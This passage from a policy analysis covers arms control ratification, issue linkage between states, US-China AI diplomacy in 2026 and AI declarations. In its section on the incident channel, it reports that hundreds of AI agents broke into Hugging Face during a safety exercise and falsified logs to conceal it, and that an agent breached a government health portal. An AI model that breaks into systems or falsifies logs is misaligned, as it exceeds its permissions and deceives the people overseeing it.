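Five months before Clinton refused the landmine treaty, the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of poison gas. The convention also lets a member demand a "challenge" inspection of any suspect site on another member's territory at short notice. The United States had proposed such inspections in 1984, with no right of refusal, according to a history published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Many senators were less keen on these inspections once foreign inspectors were about to visit American sites.

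The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the Senate could not exclude the parts it disliked and instead attached 28 conditions that bound the president. Clinton wrote in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that his administration and the Senate had spent several months preparing them. The Senate gave its consent on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the 67 it needed.

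The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* explains each condition. Six of them show how the repair worked:

| Senators' worry | Condition | Possible price |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors might carry secrets home | No samples leave the country for analysis | Inspectors cannot use outside laboratories to settle a doubtful case |
| Inspectors might enter private property against the owner's will | The government must obtain a search warrant | Inspections may take longer |
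| The treaty might force the country to relax export controls | The president certifies that it does not | Other members may read the treaty differently |
| Members might have to help Iran or Cuba defend against gas | Such states get only medical help | They have less reason to join |
| The ban on tear gas in war might cover peacekeeping | The president certifies that some uses remain legal | Some members may dispute this reading |
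| The inspectorate might become expensive | Yearly contributions stop at $25 million, adjusted for inflation | The country may fall into arrears and lose its vote |

Several of these are interpretations, but only the United States agreed to them. The U.S. Senate (1997) also told the president to inform the other members that the Senate reserved the right to attach reservations, even though the treaty bans them. It attached none in 1997.

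The rule on samples comes close to a reservation in practice. Congress went further in October 1998 with a law, now in the U.S. Code, that lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Amy Smithson had warned against this in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998). She argued that the right to refuse directly contradicted the treaty, and that other countries would use the same exemptions to turn down inspections the United States requested or to stop inspectors from having samples analysed elsewhere. The damage is hard to measure, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The exemptions may be one reason, but accusing another government without solid proof is also embarrassing.

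The chemical weapons case is the clearest of the three on whether objections were real or a pretext. The United States ratified the treaty the day after the Senate approved it with 28 conditions, and by 2023 it had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Enough senators had real objections that the conditions could resolve, though 26 still voted no. Opponents had also wanted five "killer" conditions, which the Senate struck out. Those would have prevented the president from ratifying at all, so demanding them amounted to rejecting the treaty.

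Nobody can tell which of the 28 conditions were necessary. The treaty passed with seven votes to spare, so the Senate might have approved it with fewer conditions. Some had little to do with burdens on the United States. One stated only that the treaty would not have prevented the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway.

The timetable of the Chemical Weapons Convention also helped it win Senate approval. The treaty was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the 65th ratification, with or without the United States. Members would then restrict trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. The American chemical industry supported ratification. Two years later the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which could not enter into force without the United States.

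### The test ban's list of 44

Under Article XIV, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the 44 took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power or research reactors. Frontline (1999), an Indian magazine, describes the list as the product of backroom manoeuvres to draw in states on the threshold of having nuclear weapons, such as India, Pakistan and Israel. According to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, Britain insisted on the formula, and Russia was unwilling to join without China.

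#### India's three objections

India attacked the list as illegitimate. It argued that nobody can coerce a sovereign state into signing a treaty, and that a treaty's entry into force must not depend on the signature of a state that rejects it. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would never sign while that condition remained.

The legal argument was weak, since being named on a list did not bind India to anything. But India would take the blame for blocking a treaty that most of the world wanted, and it could expect political pressure to join for as long as it stayed out.

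India also had two older objections. According to the Acronym Institute, India submitted three working papers in January 1996, months before it vetoed the text, that tied the preamble and the treaty's entry into force to a timetable for nuclear disarmament. It also wanted to remove the word "explosion" from the central ban. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* explains that the ban would then have covered laboratory experiments and computer simulations, which the established nuclear powers could use to maintain and improve their weapons without exploding any.

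Removing Article XIV would therefore probably not have been enough. The treaty would still have lacked a disarmament timetable and allowed the simulations India objected to. India's later conduct supports this. It exploded nuclear devices in May 1998 and then declared a moratorium on further tests, but it has never signed the treaty. If its government wanted to keep the option of testing in 1996, it had reason to reject any version of the ban, even one without Article XIV.

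India's demand for a disarmament timetable was not necessarily a pretext as well. India had asked for one repeatedly, and the nuclear powers always refused, so it is unclear whether India would have signed a treaty that included one or found another objection.

#### The Senate vote of 1999

When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, supporters were 19 votes short of two-thirds of the full Senate. Putnam would call this "involuntary defection" because the president had made a promise abroad that he could not get ratified at home.

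The senators who opposed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty argued mainly that other countries could hide very small explosions, and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads. Article XIV was not their main concern. Both arguments were about underground tests, which Kennedy's negotiators had left out of the 1963 test ban. Conditions like those that saved the Chemical Weapons Convention could not easily have met these objections. An American right to carry out small tests would have contradicted the treaty's central promise, and a delay long enough to settle the doubts about old warheads could have lasted decades.

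By the pretext test, the obstacle was the ban itself. Yet the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992, so in practice it has done what the treaty would require, while its refusal has kept open the option to test. This suggests that many opponents valued the freedom to test more than testing itself, though it does not show how they would have voted on a ban with a fixed end date, which nobody offered them.

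President George W. Bush made clear when he took office that he would not seek ratification, and the United States did not attend the treaty's conferences for years after 1999, according to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

#### Thirty years later

By May 1997, 41 of the 44 states had signed, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). The other three, India, Pakistan and North Korea, still have not signed, and six of the signatories are not parties.

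Some hold-outs have made joining conditional on what other states do. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported around 2010 that Pakistan had promised to sign once India did. It also expected American ratification to put pressure on Egypt, which relied on American aid. If these accounts are right, one or two ratifications could lead to several more, but without them the other hold-outs will stay out.

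The treaty has a weak procedure for this situation. If it was not in force three years after it opened for signature, a majority of the states that had ratified it could call a conference to examine the problem, as UNODA's *History of the Treaty* describes. The conference can encourage the missing states to join, but it cannot remove them from the list.

### What a list of required states does

A required list protects members from hold-outs. In the payoff model, each member loses h points a year to a hold-out while that member holds back. If the treaty does not start until the hold-out joins, no state has to hold back alone, so h is zero. Each state can safely ratify early, because ratifying commits it to stop only if the others do. Until the treaty starts, a state that has ratified has only the lighter duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

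The cost is that each named state gets a veto, and the vetoes add up quickly. Suppose each state on a list independently has the same chance of ratifying:

| Named states | Chance the treaty starts if each is 99% likely to ratify | If each is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 44 | 64% | 10% |

Real governments do not decide independently. The chances are better than those in the table if most governments would follow a leader and worse if each waits for another to go first, but in both cases 44 vetoes are far harder to overcome than two.

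Requiring every state on a list to ratify before a treaty takes effect also makes ratification a weaker sign of a government's intentions. A state that is sure another will block the treaty can ratify and be praised for it while expecting never to have to comply. Its willingness to comply is tested only if the last holdout ratifies.

The landmine and chemical weapons treaties required a set number of ratifications without naming states, so no single state could veto their entry into force. Willing governments could therefore start without the states that had the largest armies or stockpiles, as happened with the landmine treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, plus any 40 other states. It could not take effect without the superpowers, but no single state outside the three could block it.

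The length of the list of states that must ratify should depend on how much harm each absent state could do. A superpower that kept testing would have made the test ban worthless to its rival, so both belonged on the list. It is much harder to see why the other members needed protection from every country with a research reactor. The drafters listed India to bring it into the treaty, but this also gave India the power to keep the treaty from taking effect. India could then ask for something in exchange for its consent, and it wanted a promise on disarmament, a separate subject from testing.

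## Linking an agreement to other demands

India's demand for a disarmament promise is an example of linkage, in which a state makes agreement on one issue depend on concessions on another. States can link issues by settling them in one package, so that each state accepts a loss on one issue in exchange for a gain on another. A state can also set a precondition, refusing to negotiate until the other side gives something up, or suspend talks to punish the other side for something unrelated.

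Two issues are linked if a state's decision on one depends on what it gets on the other. Leaders can discuss two issues at the same meeting without linking them.

### How a package can make a deal possible

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating over a limit on AI and over American concessions on chips. In this invented example, each number is what a country gains or loses compared with having no agreement:

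| Proposal | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI limit alone | +4 | −2 | China refuses |
| Chip concessions alone | −1 | +5 | The United States refuses |
| AI limit and chip concessions | +3 | +3 | Both accept |
| Both, plus a Chinese demand on Taiwan worth −6 and +6 | −3 | +9 | The United States refuses |

In principle, the United States could get the AI limit without involving chips by paying China something worth between 2 and 4 points. Tollison and Willett (1979) point out in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* that governments find such payments politically difficult. A concession on a second issue can replace the payment, and this works best when each issue mainly benefits a different country.

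*Negotiation Arithmetic* (Sebenius 1983) shows that adding an issue can also destroy a deal, as the Taiwan demand does here. The demand leaves the combined gain at 6 points, because whatever China gains from it the United States loses. China could save the deal only by giving back at least 3 of the 6 points it gains from the demand.

Countries can also reduce the size of a concession. China would break even if the United States made only 40 percent of the chip concessions, so the two governments could agree on a package and still argue for years over its size. The United States could accept a demand about Taiwan up to half as large, such as a change in official wording, if Congress and U.S. allies would tolerate it.

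Linkage can also help enforce a package. Suppose the values in the table recur every year and the United States delivers the chips gradually. If China broke the AI limit, it would get 5 points a year instead of 3 until the United States noticed and stopped the deliveries, and nothing afterwards. If detection takes a year, the formula in the payoff model gives a minimum discount factor of (5−3)/(5−0), or 0.4. If the United States delivered all the chips at the start, it would have nothing left to withhold.

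The table's totals leave out how the terms affect each other. A cap on AI training would make extra chips less dangerous to the United States but also less useful to China. If the concessions were then worth less than 2 points to China, they would no longer make up for the AI limit.

*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) examined European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, including those that failed, and found that offers of trade concessions substantially increased the chance of agreement. Allies have more interests in common than rivals do, so the finding is only indirect evidence about arms control.

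### Why preconditions and suspensions often fail

A precondition requires one side to make a concession before it knows what it will get in return. If China refused to discuss AI until it had its Taiwan concession, the United States would have to give up 6 points for the chance of a package worth 3. The United States might refuse even a much smaller demand, because China could take the concession and then reject the AI limit.

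Suspending talks usually hurts both sides, so it is more attractive to the side that values the talks less. Suppose the talks are worth 2 points to the United States and 0.5 points to China. If China suspends them, it loses 0.5 points and the United States loses 2. But if the arms sale that provoked China is worth 3 points to the United States, the United States will go ahead with the sale and lose the talks.

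### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of promises

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how a package can attract members even when its promises are uneven. The treaty allowed only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep nuclear weapons. The other members promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear programmes. In return, members with advanced civilian nuclear technology promised to share it, and all members promised "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

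The superpowers' matching drafts of the treaty in August 1967 contained no article on disarmament. Mexico and other non-nuclear states pressed for one, and the superpowers added it in January 1968.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of restraint was much firmer than its promise of disarmament. Inspectors could check whether a country was diverting uranium to a bomb, but the treaty set no date for disarmament and made nobody responsible for checking progress towards it. The nuclear powers could therefore join without committing to much, and the world's nuclear arsenal kept growing until 1986. India and other critics have long complained about this vagueness.

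Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had another chance to bargain in 1995, when its 25-year term ended. They agreed to extend it indefinitely in a package that included a promise to complete a nuclear test ban by 1996 and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states wanted. Negotiators finished the text of the test ban in time, but the Middle Eastern zone still does not exist, and a dispute over it caused the treaty's 2015 review conference to fail. The Arab states had given up their best means of insisting on the zone when they agreed to make the treaty permanent.

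It is hard to tell how much the package contributed to the success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it seems to have worked best on states that needed little persuading. About 190 states have joined, but many had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, and others could rely on American or Soviet protection. India, Pakistan and Israel had more to give up, and none has joined. France and China stayed out until 1992, and the treaty let them keep the nuclear arsenals they had long had.

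### The fissile-material deadlock

A nuclear explosion requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile material. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to end its production for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament agreed in 1995 to negotiate one, but it held only a few weeks of talks, in 1998, and could not agree to continue them.

China then insisted that the Conference also negotiate on preventing an arms race in outer space. The two issues were connected because China feared that American missile defences, possibly including weapons in space, would weaken its small nuclear force. It might then need more warheads and more material to make them. But the United States refused to negotiate on space, and the consensus rule allowed either country to block a programme of work.

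In 2003 China dropped its demand for negotiations on space and accepted discussions instead. By then the American government had doubts about the fissile-material treaty, and in 2004 it announced that effective verification was not realistic. The Obama administration reversed that position, and in May 2009 the Conference's 65 members adopted a programme that combined negotiations on fissile material with discussions on space.

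Pakistan then stopped the Conference from carrying out the programme. It wanted the treaty to cover existing stocks of fissile material, because a ban on new production alone would preserve India's advantage. It also objected to a 2008 decision by nuclear exporters to allow India to import fuel for its civilian reactors, which let India keep more of its own uranium for weapons. Negotiations on the treaty have still not begun.

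China's precondition therefore explains only part of the deadlock. It delayed the talks for several years, but no treaty followed when China dropped it, because Pakistan's main objection was to the terms of the ban itself. A linkage can still do lasting damage under a consensus rule if other states find new reasons to object during the delay.

### Reykjavik and the missiles that escaped the package

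When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve both sides' long-range nuclear weapons and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In exchange, he wanted both countries to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years and keep tests of space-based missile defences inside the laboratory.

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to an agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Each side would have kept only 100 warheads on these missiles, all outside Europe, and the leaders even discussed giving up all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev would not accept the missile cuts unless Reagan confined his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

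Unlike the AI limit in the example, the missile cuts were acceptable to both countries without a second issue. Suppose the cuts were worth 2 points to each country, while the limit on missile defence was worth −5 to the United States and +3 to the Soviet Union. Both countries could accept the cuts alone, but the package would leave the United States 3 points worse off.

Gorbachev had a reason to link missile cuts to missile defence. If both sides cut their long-range missiles and the United States also built a working defence, the United States might be able to strike first and stop most of the surviving Soviet missiles. This argument applied much less to intermediate-range missiles in Europe, because Reagan's programme was chiefly a defence against long-range ones. Gorbachev had indicated earlier in 1986 that he might settle intermediate-range missiles separately, but at Reykjavik he tied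 them to missile defence again.

On 28 February 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped making a deal on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to the US space-based missile defence programme. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged this that week. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, had also argued publicly that the Soviet Union could overcome a space-based defence and so did not need to delay missile cuts to stop one. Gorbachev later gave up the 100 warheads he would have kept in Asia, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

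Gorbachev kept cuts in long-range weapons linked to missile defence for longer. The Soviet Union dropped that condition in September 1989 and signed the START treaty with the United States in July 1991. This strengthens the case that the linkage was a real obstacle, though the Soviet Union was also in a much weaker position by then.

Gorbachev gave up less by separating missile cuts from missile defence than he might have a year earlier. The US Congress was already cutting Reagan's requests for missile defence money, and in 1987 it restricted tests that relied on a looser reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. This gave Gorbachev some of what he wanted without his having to trade missile cuts for it.

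### China's suspension of arms control talks in 2024

American and Chinese officials held arms control consultations in November 2023, their first in nearly five years. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had put off talks about a second round. It said it did so because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory.

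The suspension did not stop the arms sales. China kept some contact on nuclear risks, and four months later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China had little to lose by suspending the consultations, because it opposed limits on its smaller arsenal and disliked disclosing its plans. China may therefore have used Taiwan partly as an excuse to leave talks it did not want.

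China had used similar tactics in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It cancelled several military dialogues and suspended talks on climate change. The climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met that November, but regular military contacts took about another year to recover.

### Minerals, chips and trade

The United States and China agreed on a trade package in late 2025. According to the White House, China promised to remove its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and to stop retaliating against American chip companies. The United States agreed to lower some tariffs and suspended for a year a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Neither country promised to limit AI as part of the package.

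In May 2026 President Trump visited Beijing, where he and Xi agreed to build what the White House called "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft, but fnnews (2026) reported that the two sides reached no specific agreement on rare earths.

Asia Times reported that Xi urged the Americans to take extra care over Taiwan. The American fact sheet did not mention Taiwan, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*, although the issue reportedly featured prominently in the leaders' private talks. Neither account shows that Xi made any of the trade deals conditional on Taiwan.

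### The September summit

The first US-China AI dialogue of Trump's second term was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations between the two countries, according to China's Commerce Ministry, as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The consultations were held in the United States shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Officials from the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

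The White House fact sheet on the summit covered both AI and trade. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", Trump's preferred term for AI being "Super Intelligence". The two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The fact sheet also included lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028.

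Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to keep working on shortages of rare earths, and that Trump argued for arms control talks with both China and Russia. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

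China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that continuing the AI dialogue with the United States was "integral to the vision" of a stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He added that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. His remarks suggest that a serious quarrel could affect the dialogue, but he did not make the talks conditional on chips, tariffs or Taiwan.

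The summit was therefore a package in the loose sense that leaders announced several results together, but not clearly in Tollison and Willett's sense, because there is no sign that either side accepted a loss on AI in exchange for a gain on trade. Neither had agreed to limit AI, so there was little loss to compensate for.

### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule tightening its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the rule increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. Without such a rule, a Chinese developer could rent computing power from a data centre abroad instead of buying restricted chips.

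The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also leading the AI dialogue for the United States, so he was responsible for both cooperating with China on AI risks and restricting its supply of chips. He evidently did not think the United States had to relax its chip controls to start the dialogue.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times (2026). The Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures if the two governments could not resolve the dispute (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). China could respond with its own export controls, since its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. The wider trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027.

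A threat of this kind links chips to whatever China might restrict in return, but it does not necessarily link either to AI safety. China did not immediately suspend other talks, although it had done so in 2024. Xi met Trump, and military officials from the two countries discussed safety at sea and in the air from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that agricultural talks followed on 23 and 24 November.

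These meetings suggest that China had decided to keep the disputes separate, at least for the time being. It may have been saving its response for later. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis quoted in The Straits Times, thought Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of preventing further export controls. If so, China had good reason to protect its relationship with him even while objecting to his government's rule.

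### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for human control of AI and more communication on its risks. He also told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that his country did not support Taiwanese independence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The account does not mention chips or a session of the AI dialogue.

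The United States had not published its own account of the meeting when The Straits Times reported on it, so the American account comes mainly from remarks to journalists. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

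Trump also said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling it none. He acknowledged that this would encourage China to make its own. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the same day that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that China was ordering few.

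If Bessent is right about the orders, permission to buy H200s may be worth much less to China than the 5 points in the example. The United States might have to offer better chips to get an AI limit, which would be a larger concession. Renewed access to foreign data centres might now be worth more, because the November rule restricted it. But there is no evidence that American officials wrote the rule to have something to trade.

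According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained which operations count as major under the military AI understanding that Bessent announced, or how anyone would check compliance. Bessent said the understanding would not affect competition over AI, so he did not present it as something given in return for concessions on chips.

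### Whether the November dialogue took place

The AI dialogue does not appear to have met in Shenzhen. Bessent had said on 10 November that the summit would "advance" the dialogue, but the leaders' discussion of AI was not the promised session. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) says the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round and were preparing for it within their trade consultations.

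Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the session as due to take place that month, so the session had probably not happened by then. Whether it went ahead on the 27th is unconfirmed.

China's suspension of its ban on mineral exports was due to expire on the same day, but that does not prove linkage, because China had set the date a year earlier, before the dialogue existed. Postponing the session would not prove it either, unless an official gave the chip rule as the reason or China made a new date depend on a concession.

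### Which issues were really linked

The public record supports some claims of linkage much better than others:

| Issues | Evidence connecting them | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control talks and Taiwan, 2024 | China said it had stopped the talks because of arms sales | Documented suspension |
| Rare earths, tariffs and export controls, 2025 | One deal contained commitments on all three | Documented package |
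| The chip rule and China's trade policy, November 2026 | China threatened countermeasures | Documented threat |
| The AI dialogue and trade, 2026 | The same officials ran both, and the leaders announced results together | Close connection, but no known condition |
| The AI dialogue and chips, 2026 | The United States tightened controls while preparing for the talks | No documented linkage |
| The AI dialogue and Taiwan, 2026 | Xi raised both in Shenzhen | No documented linkage |

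Governments may set conditions privately, so the last three rows are provisional. Placing the AI dialogue inside the trade consultations also means that the AI talks could stop if the consultations broke down, even if neither government had intended to link the two.

### Why both governments wanted an incident channel

Several accidents in 2026 involved AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

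An agent that can enter an Australian government site by mistake might also enter a Chinese one. Chinese officials would then see an American system attacking their network and might assume that Washington had ordered it, especially if the agent had falsified its logs. The United States could make the same mistake about a Chinese agent. A quick explanation could help prevent retaliation, and the sender would give up little by providing one, compared with accepting a limit on AI development.

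Both governments therefore had reason to want the channel without a concession on another issue. In the payoff example's terms, it might be worth a point to each, so they could agree to it on its own. This would also explain how the United States could agree to the channel in September and restrict China's access to chips in November. However, this explanation is an inference from the two governments' interests, because the passage of the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times mentions no incident as the reason for the channel.

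### What the channel leaves undefined

The two governments have not publicly said what each must report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what kinds of notification would be given. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A threshold that high might exclude an AI agent that entered a sensitive network but had not yet damaged anything.

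His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel is more useful for accidents, because a government has more reason to explain a mistake than to announce an attack. But a government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident, and the governments haven't announced any way for the other side to check.

It is also unclear who would answer a warning and how quickly. Paul Triolo suggested that each side would need technical staff to handle warnings, while Sisson thought an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the leaders quickly. A useful warning might have to describe how an agent got into a network, which could reveal a weakness in the network or a secret about the model. Triolo thought whether the channel lasted would depend partly on how the two sides protected such information.

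The governments also have not said whether the channel would stay open if one of them suspended the wider dialogue because of a dispute over Taiwan or chips. China's earlier conduct makes this a serious gap. In February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory.

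## AI declarations and weapons talks, 2023 to 2026: who joined and who declined

The United States and China have accepted several AI arrangements since 2023, including the incident channel. Each country has also declined texts that required about as little. Most of these texts are declarations that urge care with AI but do not forbid anyone to build it, so they are not partial agreements. They still show how the major powers respond when other governments ask them to sign something about AI. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons are a harder test because they could one day produce binding limits.

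### Eight declarations and a mandate

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. "Stayed out" means a state did not endorse the text.

| Text | What it asks | Binding? | United States | China | Russia | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Study the risks of frontier AI together | No | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited | Signatories said the risks cross borders |
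| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Keep military AI lawful, tested and under supervision | No | Wrote and endorsed it | Stayed out | Stayed out | China wanted countries to work through the UN |
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Use military AI responsibly and within the law | No | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited | Signatories cited security and stability |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | The same in more detail, plus human control of nuclear decisions | No | Endorsed | Stayed out | Stayed out | No detailed reason from China |
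| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party | Both leaders called for prudence with military AI |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Make AI inclusive, safe and sustainable | No | Stayed out | Endorsed | Stayed out | The United States warned against excessive regulation |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Follow 20 principles on responsibility, testing and oversight | No | Stayed out | Stayed out | Stayed out | No detailed reason from either |
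| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Spread the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation | No | Endorsed | Endorsed | Unconfirmed | The United States still rejected global governance of AI |
| Mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Draft an instrument by 2028 | Undecided | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Some states called existing law sufficient |

The United States joined six of the eight declarations and China joined five.

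The Bletchley, Paris and Delhi summits belong to one series on AI in general. China endorsed the texts from all three but did not sign the ministers' statement from the series' May 2024 summit in Seoul. The United States did not sign at Paris, where Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, did not sign at Paris either, complaining that the text was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. A year later the United States endorsed the Delhi text, although the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told that summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

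Neither the Paris statement nor the Delhi declaration would have restricted American developers, so their themes may have mattered more to the Trump administration. The Paris statement stressed inclusion and sustainability, which the administration was removing from its own policies. The Delhi declaration stressed wider use of AI, which suited the administration's aim of selling American AI abroad.

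The Political Declaration began as an American proposal at The Hague. According to iTnews' *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, it called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in AI weapons, in line with guidelines the Pentagon had updated a month earlier. The United States was asking other countries to adopt its own policy, so it gave up nothing by endorsing the declaration. Bonnie Jenkins, the American official who presented it, said any interested country could join. China's representative, Jian Tan, told the summit that countries should work through the United Nations and not seek "absolute military advantage" through AI.

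### The three REAIM texts compared

The REAIM texts became more detailed over time, but none of them restricted a type of weapon or model.

| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Respect international legal obligations | Respect the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law | Respect international law and ethical principles |
| Human responsibility | Humans oversee AI and answer for its use | Nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine | Humans are responsible throughout a system's life, with clear chains of command |
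| Testing and training | Users should understand a system's limits | Assess risks, test systems and review their legality | Assess risks, test systems robustly and train personnel |
| Sharing information | Exchange good practices | Develop confidence-building measures | Share national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security" |
| Control of nuclear weapons | Nothing | Keep human control and involvement | Nothing |
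| Future talks | Continue the dialogue | Continue the dialogue | No permanent forum |

In September 2025, an independent commission made five core recommendations. The 2026 text, *Pathways to Action*, includes only two of them, one on law and ethics and the other on human responsibility, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. Governments left out the other three: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

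Support still fell. Thirty-five of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the 2026 text on 5 February, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 by 26 February. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 countries by early July but still did not include the United States, China or Russia.

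Counts for the earlier summits vary more. RSIS gives more than 50 endorsements for 2023 and more than 60 for 2024, while iTnews reported more than 60 for 2023. China endorsed the 2023 text, as RSIS and iTnews both record, although Dawn reported that it endorsed neither of the earlier texts.

Computer Sweden's *Toppmöte om militär AI gav vaga resultat* reported that the organisers did not invite Russia to the first REAIM summit. Russia therefore did not refuse to sign there, and is a poor guide to how states respond to REAIM.

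### Whether the nuclear paragraph kept China out in 2024

China endorsed the previous text but declined the Seoul text. The nuclear paragraph was the most striking addition in Seoul, so it looks like a contested clause. China does not seem to have said publicly which part it objected to, but its later choices allow a rough test of whether it was the nuclear paragraph.

| Text | What humans should control | United States | China |
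|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, September 2024 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Endorsed | Stayed out |
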